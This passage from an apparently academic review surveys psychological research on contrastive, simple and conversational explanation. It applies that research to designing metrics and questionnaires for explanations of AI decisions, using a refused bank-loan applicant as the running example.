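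Experiments support the idea that people look for differences when they explain things. In one that Miller reviews, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. Those describing the robots mentioned more features, while those explaining concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories. Some philosophers doubt that every why-question implies a contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people who ask out of curiosity often want the whole chain of events, and that people ask contrastive questions when they are surprised. An applicant refused by an AI model is probably surprised, but an engineer studying the model may only be curious.

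### Two questions about one refusal

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, turned the difference condition into a formal definition using a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the others. Miller distinguishes an applicant's question that compares the bank's decision with something that never happened ("Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?") from one that compares two real decisions ("Why did the bank refuse me when it approved my neighbour?").

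Suppose the bank's model approves a loan if it is no more than a third of the applicant's yearly income and the applicant has never missed a payment. Our applicant earns £30,000, wants £15,000 and has a clean record. An answer to her first question is a pair of values, one actual and one hypothetical, that meets these conditions:

- The actual value is at least part of a cause of the refusal. Her income of £30,000 qualifies, because the model would have approved her on a high enough income.
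- The approval did not in fact happen.
- The hypothetical value would be at least part of a cause of approval in some case that the model allows. An income of £45,000 qualifies, because £15,000 is a third of it.
- The two values differ. This is Lipton's condition.
- Nobody could add another variable to the pair without breaking one of the other conditions.

So the bank can tell her that she earns £30,000 and needed £45,000, or equally that she asked for £15,000 and would have got £10,000. An income of £90,000 also satisfies the definition, which does not limit how far a value may move. To exclude it, a designer would have to add something like Wachter and colleagues' preference for the smallest change.

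The second question is easier for the bank because it doesn't have to search for a hypothetical case. Suppose the neighbour also earns £30,000 and has a clean record, but borrowed £10,000 and is ten years older. Income is a cause of both decisions, but it is the same in both, so it doesn't explain why they differ. Age differs, but the model doesn't use it. The answer is therefore the size of the loan.

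Miller's fuller version also covers changes to the model itself. If the neighbour had borrowed £15,000 last year, when the limit was half a person's income, the right answer would be that the bank has since changed its rule.

Miller also requires that an explanation tell the recipient something new. The basic definition assumes that the recipient understands the system but lacks some facts about the case. A loan applicant usually knows her own income but not the bank's rule. The general version of the definition fits her case better, because it allows an explanation to include part of the rule as well as the facts.

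This suggests a metric in two parts. A researcher would first replace each cited value with the corresponding value from the other case and rerun the model to see whether the refusal becomes an approval. The researcher would then calculate the share of cited factors that differ between the two cases. If the bank answered the question about the neighbour by citing both income and loan size, it would score 50% on the second part.

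The researcher has to know the contrast case to compute either part, but people often leave it unstated. "Why did you refuse me?" could mean "Why didn't you approve me?", "Why didn't you offer me a smaller loan?" or "Why did you refuse me when you approved my neighbour?" The safest solution is to ask the recipient. Where that is impossible, Miller suggests comparing the case with a normal one, such as that of a typical approved applicant.

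Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, takes a more cautious approach with software agents that act on explicit goals and beliefs. In one example, an agent fetches its staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with better coffee was out and that the agent prefers the kitchen to a shop. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, only two parts remain, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own. When the person asking doesn't state a contrast case, Winikoff's method keeps every part that matters for at least one possible contrast case. This avoids guessing the wrong case but makes the explanation longer.

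Knowing the contrast case still leaves open which differences belong in the explanation. Lipton admits he has no general account of which events count as counterparts, or of what to do when several differences push in opposite directions. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* gives the example of milk that went off because Clover didn't put it back in the fridge. The Queen didn't put it back either, but nobody would include that in the explanation. A metric for explanations of loan decisions has the same difficulty with the fact that the applicant does not earn a million pounds, so someone has to decide in advance which changes are worth considering.

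### Choosing among the causes

Even a short story can contain too many causes to mention. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a few paragraphs about a Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew the story's causal chain and found more than 20 events and 30 causes. In one version Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had taken his usual route but left early. When participants completed a sentence beginning "if only", they tended to change whichever was unusual in their version, the route or the departure time.

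Hilton and Slugoski built their abnormal conditions model on this tendency. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 required both faulty seals and oxygen in the air. People cite the seals because oxygen is present at every launch, even though the oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals were only a likely one.

It is less clear that abnormality guides the choice. Cheng and Novick (1991) ran two experiments to test a rival model against it. Other experiments suggest that people care about blame. Samland and Waldmann described to participants a department where only administrative assistants may take pens. A professor and an assistant each take one, and none are left. Participants rated the professor's action as more than three times as strong a cause as the assistant's. Miller reports that Hilton interprets people in such cases as understanding "cause" to mean something like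 "responsible".

A metric based on abnormality would rank the factors that affected the output by how unusual their values are, then check whether the explanation cites the top one. The ranking depends on a reference group. An income of £30,000 may be ordinary among all the bank's applicants but unusual among those who want to buy a flat in London. The same explanation would score well against one group and badly against the other, so researchers should report which group they used.

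### Explanation as conversation

*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) treats a cause shared by both cases being compared as background, which an explainer can leave out. For example, the United States would not have dropped an atomic bomb on Japan if the two countries had been at peace. But the war does not explain why the United States used an atomic bomb rather than conventional weapons, because the countries would have been at war either way.

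Speakers also leave out what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues tested this in *Attribution in Conversational Context*. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They chose causes they thought the listener did not know. People who habitually adjust their behaviour to their company did this no more than others, which suggests that tailoring an explanation this way takes no special social skill.

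This can be scored using Halpern and Pearl's representation of a recipient's knowledge as the set of situations the recipient considers possible. The score is the number of those situations that the explanation rules out. Suppose the applicant thinks the bank refused her because of a missed payment, her postcode, a short time in her job, or a loan too large for her income. Telling her that the loan was too large rules out three of the four. Telling the same thing to an employee who knows the rule and has read her application rules out nothing. The score is simple to calculate, but researchers would have to record what the recipient believed *before* the explanation. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard's *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation* combines the conversational view with the idea that explanations answer what-if questions, and shows that several explanatory virtues emerge from the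 combination.

Hilton took the rules of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described four groups of maxims that people follow when they try to cooperate. All four apply to the refused loan.

| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | An explanation that breaks it | What a scorer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | Cites age, which the model ignores | Access to the model |
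| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs and no more | Lists forty factors | The recipient's knowledge and purpose |
| Relation | Be relevant | Cites income when the neighbour earns the same | The contrast case |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "Loan-to-income ratio exceeds 0.33" | The words the recipient understands |

Breaking the maxim of quantity by including irrelevant facts can change people's judgments as well as waste their time. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later experiment, when the researchers told participants that the facts had been chosen at random. Listeners normally seem to assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. A long list of feature attributions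 could therefore weaken the effect of the few that matter. Researchers could measure this by adding factors with almost no influence to an explanation and checking whether people then predict the model's output less accurately.

Listeners also consider who is speaking. Dodd and Bradshaw gave participants an account of a car accident, either from a bystander or from one of the drivers. Participants trusted the bystander more, and later remembered false details as facts only when the bystander had supplied them. A loan applicant may similarly discount an explanation from the bank that refused her. Ratings of the explanation from volunteers with no stake in the loan may therefore be too high.

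All these measures treat an explanation as a single message, but a person can ask follow-up questions. Douglas Walton's model of explanatory dialogue ends with an examination, in which the explainer asks the recipient new questions to check their understanding. Michael Scriven had argued that repeating what one has heard does not prove that one understands it. A metric based on Walton's model would score the whole exchange and would need questions that the explanation has not already answered.

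### Causes and probabilities

Suppose every ball in a bag is red and you take one out. Josephson and Josephson point out that "all the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer to why *this* ball is red. A better answer is that someone painted it. Miller adds the example of a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam and learns that most students got the same mark, which doesn't tell her what was wrong with her answers.

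Experimental evidence suggests that people do not judge explanations by probability alone. Leddo and colleagues asked participants to rate possible explanations for Fred's trip to a restaurant. Participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "Fred was hungry", although two things can't be more likely together than either is alone.

Miller's claim that probabilities "probably don't matter" does not apply to every question. The contents of a bag can explain why a red ball came out of it, even if they don't explain why that ball is red. Similarly, "most people with your income and a loan this size defaulted" does not explain why this applicant would default, but it may well explain why the model gave her a risk of 72%, because the model learned from those people's records. A metric that penalised every statistic would therefore penalise a true cause of the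 output. To score the statement properly, a researcher has to know whether the applicant is asking why she would default or why the model gave her that risk.

### Reasons and mere causes

People explain deliberate behaviour differently from accidents. We ask for someone's reasons for choosing a book, but not for falling over. In Bertram Malle's theory, which Miller considers the most complete account of this difference, a reason is a belief, desire or value in light of which the person decided to act. Unintentional behaviour has only causes. For intentional behaviour, people sometimes explain where the reasons came from, citing background such as personality or culture, or they explain what made the action possible.

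O'Laughlin and Malle asked participants why several people had gone to the same department store. Participants tended to cite background, such as a sale, if the shoppers were strangers, and the shoppers' wish to spend the day together if they were friends. The wording of an explanation can also suggest that the speaker shares the person's belief. "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests this, whereas "She went back because she thinks the key is in the house" does not.

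To build a metric from this, researchers could label each statement in an explanation as a reason or a mere cause and check whether it suits the behaviour. They would first have to know whether the system has anything that works as a belief or a goal. For Winikoff's agents this is easy, because the programmers wrote the goals and beliefs into the software. The bank's model has no such parts, so a natural-sounding explanation such as "The model thought you couldn't afford it" can be checked only against a formula. Miller suggests that a quantity a system always minimises, such as cost, can be treated like a personality trait. Language models' explanations often sound like a person giving reasons, so a high score would show only that the model had used the appropriate kind of sentence.

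### Whether AI systems should explain as people do

Miller argues that these findings apply to AI because people bring the same expectations to machines. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed participants a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. Participants described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. De Graaf and Malle conclude that people will expect an AI system to explain itself in the terms they use for human behaviour. They may be right about what people expect, but an explanation can meet those expectations and still be false, just as participants described intentions that the shapes did not have.

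Winikoff directly tested whether findings about how people explain things carry over to software agents by giving participants explanations from such agents. He found some evidence that participants preferred contrastive answers and that these answers increased their trust, their confidence in the system and their feeling of understanding it. However, explanations were not clearly better than no explanation, and in some situations the full explanation was worse than none. These results support giving short, contrastive answers rather than complete ones, but they are weaker evidence that such answers help, since people can feel they understand an agent without being able to predict what it will do.

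One objection to applying these findings to AI is that a model is not a person. The objection is weaker for findings about the contrast case, limited attention and prior knowledge, because these belong to the recipient, who is human even when the explainer is not. Reasons, in Malle's sense, belong to the explainer, so findings about them transfer only if the system has something like reasons.

Human explanations also rely on shared common sense. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, give the example of Bert, who is wearing shorts because he is in Malta. This explanation makes sense to anyone who knows that Malta is warm. Similarly, if a loan officer mentions a high interest rate, the applicant can guess that it counted against her. But the model that AlMarri and colleagues trained treated a high rate as a sign that the loan would be repaid,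 so she would guess wrong. An explanation of a model may therefore have to spell out steps that a person could skip.

Language models have picked up some human habits of explanation from their training text. Kunz and Kuhlmann had three raters examine 200 answers from GPT-4, a model from 2023. At least two raters agreed that 137 of the answers contained an explanation. Of these, 79 picked out contributing factors and 86 used illustrations such as examples. An illustration such as a pizza cut into slices can help someone learn that 12 divided by 4 is 3, but it does not show how the model got the answer. That is no problem for a pupil, but it makes the illustration useless to an engineer looking for a fault. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore argue that the value of such habits depends on the user and the goal.

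A more serious objection is that selection can hide causes, because a bank that chooses which causes to mention can choose the least embarrassing ones. Miller allows that a convincing explanation might sometimes be better than a more likely one when the aim is to create trust. That would give up faithfulness for plausibility, and a refused applicant who wants to contest the decision would be worse off.

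Evidence from users also suggests that explanations shouldn't leave out too much. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether the stated causes were correct) and completeness (whether all the causes were included). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the best understanding of the system but took more effort. Participants least liked explanations that were sound but incomplete, and asked for more clarification when they received them.

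The best reply is to separate finding the causes from choosing among them. The bank would first establish which factors affected the model's output, then select those that suit the question, and keep the full list for auditors and follow-up questions. This procedure fits Miller's distinction between identifying causes and explaining them. A metric for selection would then apply only to explanations that had passed a faithfulness test. It could also penalise omitting any factor that would have changed the recipient's next step, such as a postcode that gave her grounds to complain.

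The last objection is that psychologists have often recruited students in Western countries, so their findings may not hold elsewhere. Cimpian and Salomon argue that people tend to explain things by their built-in features. For example, someone who fears spiders will tend to mention the spiders' legs rather than a parent's fear of spiders. Miller notes that the strength of this tendency varies with culture, age, expertise and other factors.

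The objection is weaker against contrast, because Lipton's case for contrast rests mainly on what different questions mean rather than on how a sample of people behaved. It is much stronger against abnormality, because people in different places disagree about what is normal and who has broken a rule. A lender using the abnormality metric in Lagos and Leeds would need a separate reference group for each city, and would have to check with local applicants that the unusual factor is the one they want to hear about.

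## Experiments on which explanations people judge to be good

Psychologists have studied which explanations people like to receive by asking participants to choose between explanations or rate them. This is more direct evidence than the way people explain things to one another. Most of these experiments concern simplicity, which also appeals to designers of metrics because a program can count the causes or words in an explanation. People usually prefer the explanation with fewer causes in laboratory puzzles, but they often prefer the one with more causes when the explanations come from everyday life.

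### One disease or two

In an early experiment, Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants that a woman felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. They may have preferred it because it was simpler, or just because it was more probable, since three separate causes are less likely to coincide than one is to occur.

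*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) used invented diseases to separate the effects of simplicity and probability on which explanations people prefer. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. The first experiment had 48 participants in two conditions. Those in the simplicity condition were not told how common the diseases were, and 96% of them chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the most satisfying explanation. In the other condition, either of two diseases could account for both symptoms, and 92% chose the more common one.

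Of the participants who chose the single disease over the pair, 39% gave as their reason that one disease was more likely, and only 17% mentioned simplicity. They may have assumed that all three diseases were equally rare, in which case having one is more likely than having two.

In the second experiment, 144 new participants learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the version that most favored the two-disease explanation, 50 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, while 610 and 620 had the other two diseases. If those two diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both, ten times as many as have Tritchet's, but 39% of participants still chose Tritchet's. Across eight versions with different numbers, participants as a group chose as if they had first thought the single disease four times as likely as the pair, then adjusted for the figures by roughly the right amount.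 Most of them could calculate a joint probability when asked, so poor arithmetic does not explain the result.

The preference for a single disease nearly disappeared when participants did not have to calculate the probabilities themselves. With odds of 3 to 2 in favour of two diseases, 61% had still chosen the single disease. When Lombrozo told another group that 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17% chose it. People seem to fall back on simplicity when they lack a clear probability, although Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) found that its influence goes beyond this role. People who receive explanations from AI systems rarely have such figures. A refused loan applicant, for example, does not know how often the bank's model turns people down for one reason and how often for two.

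### Which causes to count

Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite. If we add that depression caused the insomnia and poor appetite, the explanation has three causes instead of two. But the number of unexplained causes falls from two to one, because only the depression is unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, tested which of these numbers affects how good people judge an explanation to be.

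They used alien diseases again. In one version, the shorter explanation was two diseases that had arisen independently, and the longer one added a third disease that had caused them both. Most participants (83%) chose the longer explanation. In another version, the shorter explanation was a single disease, and the longer one added a disease that had caused it, so each had one unexplained cause. Here 44% chose the longer explanation, close to an even split. If people disliked causes in general, they would have chosen the shorter explanation both times.

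This experiment had only 36 participants after nearly half of the recruits failed checks on whether they had read the instructions. A second experiment with 291 participants gave the same pattern, even though these participants had seen how often the diseases occurred together.

This is a problem for metrics that count features. The bank might tell the applicant that she recently changed jobs, which lowered her income and cut her time with her employer. That explanation mentions three facts but leaves only the job change unexplained. A feature count would rank it below "low income and a short time in the job", while Pacer and Lombrozo's results suggest that she would find it more satisfying. A program could count unexplained causes instead, but it would need information about how the facts on an application cause one another. Most lending models don't contain this information, because they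 learn only how each fact relates to repayment.

### Answers from an internet forum

In 2017, Zemla and colleagues doubted that results about alien diseases would apply to ordinary explanations. They took eight questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations of complicated subjects, and chose three answers to each. Each of 235 participants read one of the 24 answers and rated its quality, then 20 other attributes. The researchers also drew a diagram of the causes in each answer. Some of the correlations with rated quality follow.

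| Property of the answer | Correlation with rated quality |
|---|---|
| Internal coherence (the parts fit together) | .82 |
| Articulation (it is well expressed) | .79 |
| Number of root causes | .64 |
| Number of words | .60 |
| Complexity | .49 |
| External coherence (it fits what the reader already knew) | .47 |
| Gaps in the explanation | −.65 |

Pacer and Lombrozo counted root causes, which are causes that the answer does not itself explain. Their participants preferred explanations with fewer root causes, while readers of the forum answers gave higher ratings to answers with more.

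None of these figures is precise, because they come from only 24 answers. After a strict correction for the number of attributes tested, the correlations with internal coherence, articulation and gaps remained statistically significant, but the correlation with complexity did not. Longer answers also tended to be better expressed, and length no longer predicted quality once the researchers controlled for articulation. Standard readability formulas, which use the length of words and sentences, correlated with articulation but not with quality, so they would be a poor substitute for asking people.

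A second experiment varied only the number of causes. Participants read explanations for questions such as why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. One explanation was that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and that rich couples could afford the fines. A third combined the first two. For all six questions, the combined explanation scored higher than the average of its two halves, and for three it scored significantly higher than the better half. The combined explanations usually contained more causes than participants had earlier said a good answer needed, yet none scored worse than either of its halves.

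One of these explanations cited a fall in China's death rate as a cause, but the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. Zemla and colleagues suggest that participants assumed the stated causes were true. If so, participants in the two kinds of experiment had different tasks. A participant diagnosing Treda has to decide which causes are present, so every extra cause is another claim that could be wrong. For someone who takes the causes for granted, each extra one makes the outcome seem more inevitable. A loan applicant is probably closer to the second position, because the bank presents its reasons as facts and she cannot check them.

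*The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* (2019) reports that people preferred a set of causes sufficient for the effect over the single factor that differed between the case and its alternative. This complicates the idea that a good explanation cites only what differs.

### Why the results differ

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. The growth of China's population, for example, is a more complex event than Treda's two symptoms. In their first study, participants read that a university was having a great year, along with either one or three pieces of good news about it. Across this and three similar scenarios, participants expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex after reading three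 details than after reading one, with average ratings of 5.59 and 4.95 on a nine-point scale.

Their third study, in which 523 people rated explanations that earlier participants had written, supports the idea less well. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points when the event was complex and by 0.24 points when it was simple. Matching accounts for the difference, but it should also have made people prefer simpler explanations of simple events, and they did not. The more complex explanations in this study were more elaborate but did not contain more causes, so the result is weak evidence about the kind of simplicity that Lombrozo measured.

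Another proposal concerns absent causes. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo describe an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears make a clock run slow, and a winding malfunction makes it skip. Suppose each fault is independently present in 80% of the museum's clocks. Someone who considers only the faults that are present will compare 80% for the spring-plugs with 64% (80% of 80%) for the other two together, and choose the spring-plugs.

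If each explanation also states that the remaining faults are absent, however, the spring-plugs alone have a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%. The other two faults without the spring-plugs have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%, so the complex explanation is four times as likely. In three studies with 982 participants, people tended to neglect the absences even though the explanations stated them, and so favoured the simple explanation too much. This tendency was weaker when the researchers made the absences more relevant, for example by making them necessary for the effect. Neglect of absences helps to explain why people overrate simple explanations in diagnostic puzzles, but not why readers of forum answers like complex ones.

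The third proposal is that people like simple explanations because they like efficient ways of doing things. *Doing things efficiently* (Sehl, Denison and Friedman, 2024, Cognitive Psychology) tested this in seven experiments with 2,820 participants. In one, imaginary Gozo flies turn purple if they eat the mineral calion, or if they eat both alion and balion. Some participants chose the most appealing explanation of why a fly was purple, and others chose the most appealing way to turn a fly purple. Both groups preferred the single mineral.

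These preferences often weakened or reversed when participants learned how reliable each cause was. Sehl and colleagues described rocks that become both purple and rough 65% of the time after exposure to one molecule. Two other molecules each produce one of the changes 90% of the time, so if they act independently, together they produce both changes 81% of the time. Participants given figures like these were more likely to choose the two causes, both to explain an outcome and to bring it about.

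Efficiency seems the most promising of the three proposals because it can account for preferences for either fewer or more causes. People would want the fewest causes that reliably produce the effect, and an answer on a forum may need several. However, flies and rocks with invented properties are artificial, much like alien diseases, and nobody has yet shown that efficiency explains how people rate everyday explanations.

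Research on children also raises a difficulty for the theory that the preference for simple explanations grows out of a preference for efficient action. If the theory is right, the preference for efficient action should appear at least as early as the preference for simple explanations. Bonawitz and Lombrozo found that preschool children already favour simpler explanations, but *Evaluating actions* (Sehl, Denison and Friedman, 2025) found no reliable evidence that three- and four-year-olds consider efficiency when they judge which of two characters did a better job of walking to an object. The tasks were very different, so these findings do not refute the theory.

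### A formula for combining the virtues

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that the many qualities people value in explanations are parts of a single calculation. Bayes' rule says that the probability of an explanation, given the evidence, depends on how probable it was beforehand and how strongly it predicted the evidence. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. For an explanation *E* and observations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, together called *x*:

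log *p*(*E* | *x*) = Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *E*) + log [*p*(*x* | *E*) / Π *p*(*x*ᵢ | *E*)] + Σ log *T*ⱼ(*E*) + log *π*(*E*) + constant

- The first term is *descriptiveness*, or how well the explanation predicts each observation on its own.
- The second is *co-explanation*, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use. It is the extra credit for predicting that the observations occur together.
- The third contains *theoretical values*, which do not depend on the evidence. Simplicity is one of them.
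- The fourth covers *contextual factors*, such as what the person already believes about the case.
- The constant is the same for every explanation, so it does not affect comparisons.

Suppose that after a software update, a bank's model refuses more nurses and more teachers than before. One explanation is a single fault in how the software reads public-sector employers. The other is two unrelated faults, one in the nurses' records and one in the teachers'. Assume that the single fault has an even chance of raising refusals in both groups and otherwise raises them in neither, while each separate fault is certain to raise refusals in its own group. Each fault occurs independently in one update out of 16, and context favours neither explanation. The scores below use base-2 logarithms.

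| Term | One shared fault | Two separate faults |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −2 | 0 |
| Co-explanation | +1 | 0 |
| Simplicity | −4 | −8 |
| Total | −5 | −8 |

The shared fault gives each group's refusals a probability of 1/2, which subtracts one point per group. It gives the combination a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4, which adds one point. Each fault in an explanation subtracts four points because log₂(1/16) is −4. The shared fault scores three points higher, so it is 2³, or eight, times as probable, even though the separate faults predict each observation better. If each fault occurred in half of all updates, it would subtract only one point and the explanations would tie at −2.

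The formula also shows how the experiments could reach different results. In the alien puzzles, both explanations guarantee the symptoms, so the first two terms are zero and the explanations differ only in prior probability. In a forum answer, extra causes can raise the first two terms, and a reader who takes the causes as true does not count the extra assumptions against the answer. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) similarly argue, in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, that simple explanations generally have a higher prior probability but complex ones often fit the data better. Because the formula is compatible with a preference for either kind, it does not predict which one people will prefer until someone has measured the terms.

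Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the same terms to describe bad reasoning. A conspiracy theorist may give too much weight to co-explanation and too little to simplicity. People can also count a supposed virtue against an explanation. In one experiment, participants considered why Lois painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer the explanation that she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug to the explanation that she was obsessive-compulsive. The second explanation is more unifying because it would also predict many other habits, but nobody had observed those habits. A metric that rewarded unification would therefore rank the two explanations in the opposite order.

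Another difficulty with reporting the terms as separate scores is that their sizes depend on how the researcher describes the data. If the bank recorded nurses and teachers as one group, "public employees", the shared fault would score −1 for descriptiveness and 0 for co-explanation. The total would not change, but the explanation would no longer appear to have the virtue of co-explanation.

### The sign of a simplicity score

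Research has not settled whether people outside the laboratory prefer simpler explanations, yet many designers of metrics assume that simplicity should raise an explanation's score and argue only about how much. A metric that deducted a point for each unexplained cause would match the judgments of Pacer and Lombrozo's participants but tend to rank the forum answers in the reverse of the order people preferred. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* (2021) describes the same conflict between laboratory and natural settings for medical apps, whose users have real symptoms, unlike participants diagnosing an imaginary alien.

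Researchers could collect ratings of the kind of explanation they want to score from the people who will receive it, and estimate whether each extra cause, unexplained cause or word raises or lowers the rating. They would need a separate estimate for each of the three, because the experiments give no reason to expect them to affect ratings in the same way. The result for refused loan applicants might not hold for loan officers who read fifty explanations a day.

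There may still be good reasons to keep an explanation short. A loan officer could enjoy a rich explanation and then forget half of it. A designer who argues for short explanations because of limits on memory and attention should test what officers can recall or do, rather than cite people's liking for simple explanations.

Coherence and articulation don't depend on whether an explanation is true of the model, even though both correlated strongly with quality in the forum study. The loan text that Pratama and Tseng examined was coherent and well written, but it contradicted the attribution scores. Language models also write fluently whether or not they are right, so a score for articulation would do little to distinguish their good explanations from their bad ones.

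### Liking an explanation and understanding it

All these experiments measured what people like, and people can like an explanation for bad reasons. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave participants short descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that mostly restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans or brain regions that were irrelevant to the logic. Members of the public and students on a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience, especially bad ones, but experts did not.

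Meaningless mathematics can also make research seem better. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Eriksson asked people with postgraduate degrees to judge the summaries of two research papers. He added a meaningless sentence containing an equation to one of the summaries. On average, the equation raised ratings of the research, but not among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), however, did not find that scientific jargon by itself accounted for the appeal of neuroscience in explanations.

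In AI explanations, the obvious equivalents are attribution scores given to three decimal places and confident references to a model's "layers". A loan officer without statistical training might rate an explanation more highly because it includes these details, yet be no better at predicting what the model will do. At the extreme, people may accept a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but gives no useful information.

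This is a strong objection to using ratings as a measure of understanding, but ratings are still relevant because preferences affect what people later believe and do. Lombrozo showed this in the third alien experiment, where participants saw the aliens' test results one screen at a time and later estimated how common each disease was. In one condition, 7% of the aliens had the single disease, and the two-disease explanation was twice as likely. Participants who had chosen the two diseases estimated on average that 8% of the aliens had the single disease, while those who had chosen the single disease estimated 19%. The two groups' estimates for the other diseases did not differ in this way. Pacer and Lombrozo later varied whether participants explained or estimated first, and concluded that committing to a simple but unlikely explanation distorts memory of the evidence.

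Preferences among explanations could also affect actions. Sehl and colleagues' participants favoured the same causes when choosing how to produce an outcome as when choosing how to explain it. A loan applicant who prefers "your income is too low" to an explanation involving three factors may spend a year trying to earn more, when a smaller loan would have been approved at once. A loan officer may ignore even an accurate explanation if they find it unsatisfying.

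Ratings are worth collecting as a sign of whether people will take up an explanation, but designers have a reason not to add them to a faithfulness score. If people are more likely to act on an explanation they like, a high rating makes a faithful explanation more useful but a false one more harmful. When the two scores are added, a false explanation gets a higher total the more people like it.

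## Questionnaires that ask users to rate explanations

In most of the experiments on preferences, researchers wrote questions to suit their own puzzles or forum answers, so comparing ratings across experiments reveals little. Developers who want to compare explanation methods need a questionnaire that stays the same across studies. Several now exist, and users can complete them in a few minutes, but it is much harder to establish what the total scores measure.

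### A checklist for judges and a scale for users

Hoffman and colleagues published two questionnaires in 2018. The Explanation Goodness Checklist has seven yes-or-no statements, such as that an explanation is detailed enough or helps the reader know how to use the system. Researchers or domain experts who did not build the system complete it. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is for people who have used the system. They rate eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including that the explanation "seems complete", that it is "useful to my goals" and that it lets them judge when to trust the system.

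The statements on the two lists are nearly the same, but judges and users can reach different verdicts. An expert might call the bank's explanation complete, while the refused applicant finds nothing in it she can act on. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system, so even a perfect satisfaction scale would measure a feeling. Six of the eight statements are also about how the system works in general, while the applicant wants to know about a single decision. If the bank rewords the statements to suit her, it can no longer rely on tests of the original wording.

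To choose the statements, Hoffman and colleagues gave nine candidates to 35 people at a DARPA meeting of explainable-AI researchers. Only three identified themselves as psychologists. Each person marked every statement as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. Hoffman and colleagues counted both of the first two answers as votes in favour and used them to calculate a content validity ratio, which is 0 when half the raters favour a statement and 1 when all of them do. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates, equivalent to 80% and about 72% of raters in favour. They cited a recommended minimum of 0.50 but accepted lower figures because their sample was fairly large. Charles Lawshe, who devised the ratio in 1975, counted only "essential" as a vote in favour, which makes the test harder to pass.

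The statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details" confused many raters, and the final version of the questionnaire omits it. It was the only statement that a satisfied user would disagree with. Without it, someone who tends to agree with any statement will get a high satisfaction score.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the scores separate good explanations from bad ones. A few experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. The researchers wrote bad versions, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. Eight students and junior researchers from the lead author's institute then rated good and bad explanations. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, but with only eight raters it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical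 significance (p < .08).

The printed test statistic, F = .455, probably has a misplaced decimal point, because it would give a p-value of about .5, whereas 4.55 would fit the reported p-value. The average score of 42.75 is also higher than the published scale's maximum of 40 points (eight statements at 5 points each), which suggests that the volunteers used a longer version.

### Whether the scale counts as validated

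Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the satisfaction scale "is valid". Besides the two tests above, they report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha, a common measure of reliability, approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement on a scale also tend to agree with the others.

Other researchers want more evidence before they call a scale valid. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) complain that most ratings of explanatory systems come from improvised scales that nobody has tested. These scales may be valid, they say, but there is no evidence that they are. Hoffman and colleagues did consult experts and run a trial, but the trial was very small by the standard that Schuff and colleagues set for their own scale. It tested whether scores differ between good and bad explanations, but not whether satisfaction is separate from, say, trust.

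Questionnaires that ask users to rate explanations seem partly validated. Researchers who build explainable systems agree that the statements are relevant, and answers to them are consistent. It is still unknown whether the total score from an applicant refused by a bank would reflect the quality of the bank's explanation rather than her anger at the refusal.

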